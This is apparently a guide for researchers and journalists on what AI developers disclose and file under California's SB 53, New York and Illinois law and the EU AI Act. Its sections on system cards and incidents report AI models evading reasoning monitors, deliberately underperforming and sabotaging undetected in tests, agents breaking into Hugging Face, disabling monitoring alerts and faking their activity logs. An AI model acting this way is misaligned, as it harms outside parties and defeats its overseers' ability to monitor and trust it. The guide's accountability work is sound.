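The act lets a developer put its transparency report inside a system card, and the best-known developers' cards contain far more than the law requires. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, reports on the model's ability to automate AI research, which SB 53 doesn't list as a separate catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of how the model responds to teenagers with eating disorders. It also describes security measures inside OpenAI, although the act would let the company keep its reporting on the risks of internal use confidential.

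The law doesn't require this extra material, so the developer can drop it from its next card. But the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about catastrophic risk, including what it volunteers. The ban doesn't cover a claim about eating disorders, though consumer-protection law might.

System cards often rely on one another, so reading one may not be enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 assesses the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) partly by comparing it with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had judged Fable 5 to pose very low alignment risk, and it found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. To check this conclusion, a reader also has to find out how Anthropic assessed Fable 5.

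### Checking GPT-6 Astra's card against SB 53

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its system card on September 3, 2026. The table compares the main requirements for a transparency report with the card and with OpenAI's post about its release plans. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, one of which is Critical.

| SB 53 requirement | What OpenAI published | What an outsider can check |
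|---|---|---|
| Release date | September 3, 2026 | The date, against news reports and archived pages |
| General restrictions on use | Advanced cybersecurity work initially open only to a group of testers | What the public version refuses to do, but not how OpenAI chose the testers |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | An assessment of cyber capabilities under the Preparedness Framework | Whether the card applies the same thresholds as the published framework |
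| Results | Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity | Very little without access to the restricted capabilities |
| Third-party involvement | External jailbreak testing, and prompt-injection tests with the firm Gray Swan | Whether the outside testers confirm the account |
| Other steps under the framework | Stricter isolation, encrypted copies of the model, monitoring, and alignment tests that can block internal use | Almost nothing without staff testimony or internal records |

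The other required items include the supported languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Readers should be able to check whether these are present by searching the card and the pages it links to. Readers learn little about safety from them, but an omission would be easy to prove.

The cybersecurity result is more informative. OpenAI explains that a model at the Critical level, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI placed its own model, Astra, at this level under its own definition. It had a reason not to do so lightly, because the finding led to stricter controls. But the finding also advertised Astra's capabilities, so it isn't purely an admission against interest.

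OpenAI's card also includes a finding about monitoring that is more clearly unwelcome for the company. Astra writes out its reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI uses monitors to look for signs of misbehavior in that text. OpenAI reports that Astra controls this reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI says that Astra is still less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. A critic can reasonably give the admission more weight than the reassurance, but both come from OpenAI.

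### What a reader can't reproduce

Outsiders can give Astra their own prompts, but they can't easily repeat OpenAI's tests, because the company ran many of them on the model without the safeguards added to the public product. A researcher who tries a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, is therefore testing a different system. If the jailbreak fails, the researcher may not know whether the model or an added safeguard stopped it.

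The test material is another obstacle. OpenAI based some tests on difficult conversations from real use, which it may have good privacy reasons not to publish. It also used programs that generate attacks, and says that half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from a program it hadn't used to generate training data. This makes the results more credible, because a model might learn to resist only the kinds of attacks it was trained on. The card gives 95 percent confidence intervals for these tests, but not the raw data.

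Scores are also hard to compare across cards. OpenAI warns that those in earlier cards are generally not comparable with those in the Astra card, because OpenAI's test questions, policies and scoring methods change. The Astra card's scores for older models may also come from later versions of those models than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. A chart of scores copied from successive cards could therefore reflect changes in the tests rather than in the models.

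SB 53 doesn't require developers to register tests before running them, as the FDA requires companies to do with drug trials. Developers do report some bad results. For example, the Astra card reports that the model scored worse than Sol on image prompts involving hate, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI states that it dropped two older tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document or website to take over a model, because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. That is a sensible reason, but without a list of tests fixed in advance, readers can't rule out that a developer dropped or omitted another test for a worse reason.

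SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish internal disagreements either. The Astra card presents its conclusions as what "we" found. If an engineer thought the release was premature, as Morris Rosen at the Atomic Energy Commission thought the cooling criteria were unsound, the company could comply with the law without mentioning the objection.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute over SB 53 concerned the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, *Fortune*). The model was the first that OpenAI had placed at the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives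 people, sabotages research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. In its tests, it had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had agreed.

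Critics attacked both parts of this defense. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework was clear and that OpenAI should have followed it or changed it before the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

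The wording matters because SB 53 treats making a misleading statement and failing to follow a framework as separate violations. Ambiguity could help OpenAI show that it had described its compliance in good faith. But the act's good-faith exception applies only to statements, so the company could still be liable if the framework did require the safeguards. The clarification raises another question, because a company can explain an unclear rule in a system card, but if the explanation materially changes the framework, it has to publish a new version with a justification.

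The Midas Project could compare a published framework with OpenAI's public account of a release, so the dispute didn't depend on a leaked document. OpenAI had to defend its interpretation. But the public record didn't include the evidence behind the judgment about autonomy, and OpenAI gave only its experts' conclusion in its reply.

The attorney general's office told *Fortune* it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It doesn't appear to have announced a decision on the complaint since.

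### The state's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been more open about another matter, a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during internal testing. His office announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena around the beginning of October, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026). The office sued on November 16.

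Politico reported that the break-in itself fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The cover page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two much broader California laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. A safety claim published in a system card may therefore create legal trouble for a company even where SB 53 doesn't apply.

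Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight while failing to follow its own policies. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also cited OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the incident.

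The company can therefore cite its voluntary disclosures as a sign of some openness, but the state can also use them as evidence to compare with the company's earlier promises. As a result, developers' lawyers may want future cards to be more cautious, which could make them less informative.

### What transparency scores measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, is probably the broadest outside effort to score what developers publish. It rates companies on 100 indicators covering subjects such as training data, computing power, testing and the use of their models. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The scores measure only disclosure, so they don't show that IBM's models are safer.

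Other projects examine a single document. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin scores the public summaries of training data that developers prepare under EU rules. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's summary 85 out of 100 for transparency and 76 for usefulness as a document, but gives its general information section only 71 for transparency. An investigator may find the lab's record-keeping more helpful than the scores, since the page lists the dates of the summary's last update and of the evaluation, and links to an archived copy.

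Dates can differ slightly between sources. AIAL lists July 23, 2026, as the day Anthropic published Opus 5, while Anthropic's system card is dated July 24. The difference may come from time zones or a clerical error. But SB 53 requires a transparency report no later than the model's release, so the hour is worth recording as well as the day.

### Archiving documents and comparing editions

Developers revise system cards after publishing them, and SB 53's duty to justify material changes applies only to frameworks. Some companies add a change log anyway. OpenAI's log for the Astra card records several important changes in September 2026:

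- On September 9 it expanded on the limits of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.
- The same day it removed a chart from a section on models that reason about how people will grade or monitor them, saying it wanted to reduce confusion.
- On September 22 it corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, because it had set up the earlier tests incorrectly.
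- It also added an appendix that day on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so anyone researching those models needs to look in Astra's card.

The log identifies the chart that OpenAI removed but doesn't reproduce it. To see the chart, a reader needs a copy of the card from before September 9.

Comparing documents can also raise questions that readers can't resolve from a log. OpenAI's launch-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), says that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. The revised card contains nearly the same paragraph, with an extra sentence directing readers to the tests' limitations, including that the model may recognize when it is being tested. OpenAI probably added the sentence on September 9, but only a copy of the original card could confirm that.

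A short correction can change how readers should interpret a result. Six days after publishing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic changed the description of one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, so the model could process far more text during the test than the original description indicated. Anyone who had compared the result with another model's score under a fixed limit would need to reconsider the comparison.

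The safest practice is to save the complete document on the day it appears, submit its address to a public web archive, note the time, and do the same for each new edition while keeping the old files. A text-comparison program will find changes in wording, though charts and tables may need checking by eye. Sites that track revisions can help. ConductAtlas (2026), for example, logged a change to the Claude Sonnet 5 card and judged that the safety findings hadn't changed. Such a judgment is a reason to look at the two editions but shouldn't replace them as evidence.

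An investigator should keep a separate list of a company's promises, with the exact words, the date, any conditions, and where the company made each one. The list should also show whether the company kept the promise, changed it or stopped mentioning it. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it would share more about its safety tests in a system card at launch, and it did. If a promise disappears from a later edition, the investigator should look for a replacement elsewhere before concluding that the company has abandoned it.

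Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 originally described a commitment that applied to "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic changed "all future models" to "all future frontier models", saying the new wording accurately reflected the commitment in the Opus 4.5 card. The added word matters because it could exclude some models. A reader would have to check the Opus 4.5 card, preferably in a copy saved before the revision, to find out whether Anthropic had narrowed its commitment or corrected a mistake.

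## What developers file with American states in confidence

SB 53 also makes developers send California some information that they don't have to publish. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response, receives reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. The public has no right to see the reports or the summaries. New York and Illinois will start collecting incident reports in 2027.

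### What Cal OES receives

A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police or another public safety agency, within 24 hours. The developer would still have to report to Cal OES within 15 days, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the bill passed.

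The report to Cal OES can be brief. It must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report when it learns more, but doesn't have to. Since the law doesn't require logs, transcripts or the developer's own investigation, an official with full access to the file may find only a few paragraphs.

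Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and gives to the office in writing. They could be valuable because companies use models on their own work before releasing them, and the published transparency reports cover only released models. But the law has no rules about the summaries' length or the methods behind them, and a developer that carried out no assessment in a quarter arguably has nothing to send.

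Developers submit both kinds of document through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Members of the public can also use the portal to report incidents. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The secrecy rules seem to cover both, so members of the public who file a report may want to keep a copy, which SB 53 doesn't stop them from publishing.

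### What counts as a critical safety incident

The text of the act, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, defines a critical safety incident as any of these events:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
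3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under the law's definition, a developer wouldn't have to report that a foreign intelligence service had stolen the weights of the world's most capable model unless the theft led to an injury. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count toward the act's $1 billion property-damage threshold for catastrophic risk. A model that escaped and did $900 million of damage without hurting anyone could also fall outside the definition, unless it had deceived its developer.

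Only the clause on deception covers events that harm nobody, and news reports about the law often omit or misread it. The act excludes evaluations only from this clause, and only if they are designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running when its agents broke into Hugging Face, but that evaluation was meant to measure hacking ability. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, an independent report found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which arguably meets the first half of the clause. It would be harder to show that this demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the act doesn't explain.

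Cal OES concluded that the break-in wasn't reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in its Homeland Security Division, told a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, that it "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair description of the law, but many people would expect a safety regulator to hear about an incident like this one.

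The state's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that the definition may miss many events. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had publicly reported only 27. These allegations are unproven, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. Still, if the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold, most of the others probably did too.

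SB 53's whistleblower provisions contain a second, slightly wider definition, which includes unauthorized access to weights that causes property damage and covers general-purpose models below the computing threshold. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but doesn't add to what companies must report.

### Who can see the filings

SB 53 exempts some reports from the California Public Records Act, the state's equivalent of FOIA. The exemption, in section 22757.13(f) of the Business and Professions Code (reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack), covers incident reports submitted to Cal OES, reports on assessments of risk from developers' internal use of their models, and reports from covered employees, whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It applies whatever the reports contain, so a requester can't obtain one by showing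 that it contains no secrets.

The clause removes the public's right to obtain incident reports, but doesn't expressly forbid Cal OES from releasing them. The office has less freedom with the reports on internal use, because the act requires it to limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

Cal OES and the attorney general are allowed but not required to share incident reports and employees' reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The provision doesn't mention the summaries of risks from internal use. If a federal agency received a copy of an incident report, a requester could ask for it under FOIA, though the agency might have grounds for refusing.

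California could also receive fewer reports. Cal OES may decide that a federal reporting rule is at least as strict as the state's and let developers comply with that rule instead, even if it doesn't require them to send reports to California.

Beginning on January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The act doesn't require Cal OES to publish the report, although the committee assumed in its analysis that it would. The exemption doesn't mention the annual report, so a request for a copy should have a good chance of succeeding. Since very few companies train frontier models, Cal OES may have to remove most of the detail to keep them anonymous, but even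 a total number of incidents would be useful.

Cal OES doesn't appear to have announced how many reports it has received. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that none of the frontier companies had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. If Cal OES has received no reports, outsiders can't tell whether nothing reportable has happened or companies are failing to report.

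### Why the Legislature closed the files

California's constitution requires legislators to justify any law that limits access to official records. Section 6 of SB 53 justifies exempting these filings on the grounds that they may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". This makes sense for a report about an unfixed security flaw. But the exemption has no end date, so it also covers reports about flaws that a developer fixed years ago.

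Earlier proposals would have made more information public. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given the public redacted versions of the records it required and let the attorney general ask for the full text. According to the committee's analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 required developers to publish risk assessments of the models they used internally. Legislators replaced that requirement with the confidential summaries to address opponents' concerns. They also limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, critics said the amendments left loopholes.

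The audits might not have helped outsiders much. According to the bill summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), each auditor would have sent the attorney general only a high-level summary, and one version of the bill would have exempted that summary from the Public Records Act.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, jointly complained that the amended bill still demanded too much. They said quarterly reports were unnecessary and that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain them. The security concern is reasonable, because Cal OES would hold sensitive information about several companies in one place. The groups also wanted developers to be able to leave secrets out of their published documents without justifying each redaction.

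They also objected to the 15-day deadline, since a developer might not know all the facts by then, and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any punishment. The deadline complaint seems weaker if the first report needs only a short statement, which the developer can amend later.

### A records request to Cal OES

A researcher who wants to know whether the reporting system is working should ask for records about the program, because a request for "all critical safety incident reports from OpenAI" will almost certainly fail. The request should mention the California Cybersecurity Integration Center so that Cal OES knows where to search. The table sorts some possible requests by how SB 53's exemption probably applies to them.

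| Record | SB 53's exemption | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, including amended ones | Applies | Refusal |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Applies | Refusal |
| Covered employees' reports | Applies | Refusal |
| Blank forms and instructions for the portal | Arguably doesn't apply | Release |
| Procedures for reviewing and sharing reports | Arguably doesn't apply | Release, perhaps with security details redacted |
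| Job descriptions, staff numbers and budgets | Arguably doesn't apply | Release |
| Contracts for building or running the portal | Arguably doesn't apply | Release, perhaps with some technical details redacted |
| Letters in which developers set their own schedule for summaries | Arguably doesn't apply | A dispute, because the letters would identify companies |
| General correspondence with developers about the program | Depends on the content | Partial release |
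| A log or chart showing how many reports have arrived | Arguably doesn't apply to the totals | A dispute, especially if the number is small |

The letters about reporting schedules may be the most revealing item on the list. They would show that a company had contacted Cal OES about its duties and how often it planned to report, without disclosing its assessments. A company that reports every three months doesn't need to send one, so outsiders couldn't conclude anything from a missing letter.

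To get the totals, the researcher could ask for "records sufficient to show the number of incident reports received from developers in each month of 2026". If Cal OES refuses, the researcher can point out that SB 53 requires aggregated information to go to the Legislature. Cal OES might tell the researcher to wait for the annual report, or argue that a total of one or two could identify a company. The agency may also have no document that contains the number, so it helps to ask for any log, chart or briefing that mentions it.

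Someone at Cal OES presumably compared the Hugging Face break-in with the definition before Snow told the hearing that it didn't qualify, so the researcher could also request Snow's prepared remarks, any briefing papers, and any document stating which part of the definition the office had considered. Cal OES might withhold legal advice or internal discussion, but it would have more trouble justifying withholding a final statement of how it interprets the law.

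Some of the office's procedures may still be unfinished, so a request that produces nothing in 2026 may be worth repeating in 2027. In their November 2026 report, Ziosi and colleagues say that how to triage information about AI incidents is one of the choices California makes at the start of implementation. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, now works at Cal OES.

The Public Records Act normally gives an agency ten days to say whether it has records it can release, and up to 14 more in unusual circumstances. The records themselves may arrive later. The requester should ask Cal OES to name the exemption behind each refusal and to release any part of a document that isn't exempt.

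### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has a 72-hour reporting deadline, which is shorter than California's. The committee's analysis of SB 53 compares the California bill with the version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in 2025. That version required a safety framework but not a transparency report for each released model, and it protected contractors as well as employees who reported problems. Fines for violating its transparency rules could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

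The committee made this comparison before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, and New York later amended it, so a researcher should check each detail against the final act. The most important detail is whether the act has an exemption like California's. Without one, an agency that wanted to withhold an incident report would have to rely on the general exemptions in New York's Freedom of Information Law, such as the one for trade secrets.

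Illinois's SB 315 was the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Filed with the state | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports | Incident reports |
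| Published by developers | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Safety frameworks | Safety frameworks |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Annual, from 2028 |

What outsiders can learn from the Illinois audits depends on who receives the full report, whether anyone must publish a summary, and whether the state's Freedom of Information Act applies to either. California's abandoned audit provision, for example, would have left the full report with the developer and given the attorney general a summary, so a public-records request might have produced nothing even though an audit had taken place.

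### California's auditor laws and the proposed changes

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about who might carry out audits in California, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations", which can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

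Neither description mentions a duty for frontier developers to hire an auditor. Newsom seems to have seen this as a gap too. In his September executive order, he asked for recommendations on requiring outside evaluators and independent verification of developers' safety frameworks, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). For now, outsiders may learn more about auditors than about the models from the new laws. A registry could help a researcher identify who is qualified to examine a company, but there may be no audit report, or none the researcher can read.

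The same order asked how California could make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". OpenAI had already said in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

Newsom's expert panel published its recommendations in November. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the panel proposed mandatory independent testing and wider incident reporting, with a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days. It also wanted the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, because an auditor that depends on a company for its next job may hesitate to criticize it. Rif Saurous, who works at the testing nonprofit METR, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms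 with AI developers.

These changes would give the state more information, but a wider reporting duty wouldn't make the reports public unless legislators also changed the exemption. They can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7.

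## What the EU AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute hold, and how to ask for it

European regulators can collect much more about frontier models than California does. The European Commission's AI Office receives full safety reports from companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice, and since August 2026 it can demand documents from any developer that offers a model in the EU. Little of this is public. But the EU has no blanket exemption like the one that covers California's incident reports, so an outsider can ask for a document, and the Commission must give a legal reason if it refuses. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but only with their developers' agreement.

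### What reaches the AI Office

The EU's AI Act places duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and adds more for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have the extra duties, but warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years.

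The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets the deadlines for the frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports in this table. The other items come from the act itself.

| Document | What triggers it | When the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of a model with systemic risk | The model meets the threshold, or the provider knows that it will | Within two weeks |
| Technical documentation | A request from the AI Office | By the date in the request |
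| Safety and security framework | The company approves or updates it | Within five business days |
| Model Report | The company releases the model | By the release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and has an interim report |
| Updated Model Report | The case for the model's safety weakens, or six months pass for one of the company's most capable models | Within five business days of approval |
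| Serious-incident report | The company learns that its model was involved | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Answers to other questions | A request for information | By the date in the request |

An outside critic would be most interested in the Model Report. In it, the company must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, state what would invalidate that conclusion, and describe how it decided to proceed. The company must also give all the test results relevant to understanding the risks, explain how it scored them, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The company may redact the report only where a national security law requires it.

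This is much closer to the raw data in a drug company's file than anything California collects. Someone reading the samples could check, for example, whether a scoring rule made sense or whether a model seemed to notice it was being tested. But five samples are too few to show how often a rare failure occurs. The company also doesn't have to record which employees opposed the release.

Some documents stay with the developer until the AI Office asks for them. Signatories keep detailed descriptions of each model's architecture, tests and safeguards for at least ten years. They must also keep track of their key decisions about risk, but may wait for a request before compiling this information. The compiled record may therefore not exist yet when an outsider asks the Commission for it.

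### Companies that didn't sign the Code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta hasn't signed any of it.

The AI Act still applies to Meta. If Meta has a model with systemic risk, it must notify the Commission, keep technical documentation, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and answer requests for information. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show compliance in other appropriate ways. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

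The difference affects how an outsider should word a request. The AI Office may have letters and explanations from Meta that contain much of the same information as a Model Report, but no document with that title. It's safer to name the model and ask for "documents in which Meta describes its assessment of systemic risk".

The AI Office may hold little on older models, because companies have until August 2, 2027, to bring models released before August 2, 2025, into compliance.

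### Incident reports and the exemption for testing

Under the Code, the deadline for an initial incident report depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

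The company then updates the report at least every four weeks and sends a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final version must analyze the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed. California asks for only a short statement, and wouldn't require one for stolen weights unless somebody was hurt.

But an incident during testing may fall outside these rules. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model's release, except testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) says it's unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test environment and affects real systems. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the exemption probably covers the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, counters that one of the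 models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe and that its provider has to report serious incidents.

The Alliance seems to have the better argument about that model. The Code treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model, so OpenAI couldn't easily claim that a test version of Sol was a separate, unreleased product. But the Code can't extend the act. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier takes a broader view of the act itself. He said that the Commission can enforce it from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

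The Commission has at least some information about the incidents. Officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their models' break-ins before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. A requester who asks for "notifications, emails and meeting notes" about an incident does not have to prove that any of them was a formal incident report.

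### The information requests of August 2026

Before August 2, 2026, the AI Office depended on companies' cooperation. It received information from them and held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. Since that date, the Commission has been able to demand information, order access to models and impose fines.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29, but at least some requests must have gone out earlier, because Borak (2026) reported them on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

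The requests fell into two groups. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in the earlier dialogues. These companies were asked for the summaries and for an account of how they comply with copyright law.

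According to Mondaq, the AI Office has the power to require documents about AI models, although the letters' title, "Simple request for information", could suggest that answering was optional. Mondaq says companies may decline a simple request about certain AI systems, such as applications built on a model. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin says the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request or giving misleading answers, according to The Next Web. The maximum fine for a model provider is 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

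Henna Virkkunen, the European technology commissioner, confirmed the first use of the new powers but didn't name the companies that had received requests, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By October 11 the Commission was reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission has said the rules are working because they have already forced companies to supply information, but Regnier declined to give details.

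The press has since identified two recipients. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays more of the Euronews article, the AI Office sent both companies requests because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It isn't clear whether these were the August letters or later ones, so a request for them should cover a range of dates.

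### What developers have to publish

Every provider must publish a summary of the content used to train its model. The summary follows a Commission template and must list the main data collections, according to IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*. It can help copyright owners but contains almost nothing about safety tests. Before enforcement began, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions of their training data. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 has since scored well for transparency in the Dublin review discussed earlier.

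The Code's rule on publishing safety documents is weaker. Signatories must publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable earlier one.

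Companies don't have to publish their technical documentation. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) only encourages them to consider releasing some of it. A signatory must publish contact details through which the AI Office and businesses that build on its model can ask for information, but this doesn't give journalists or researchers a right to an answer.

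Researchers with technical skills can also seek to test the models themselves. The safety chapter requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Companies must publish the criteria for choosing these evaluators. They can't retaliate against an evaluator who follows the rules, and they can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators would produce new evidence rather than read the company's file, but they wouldn't need the Commission's help to publish it.

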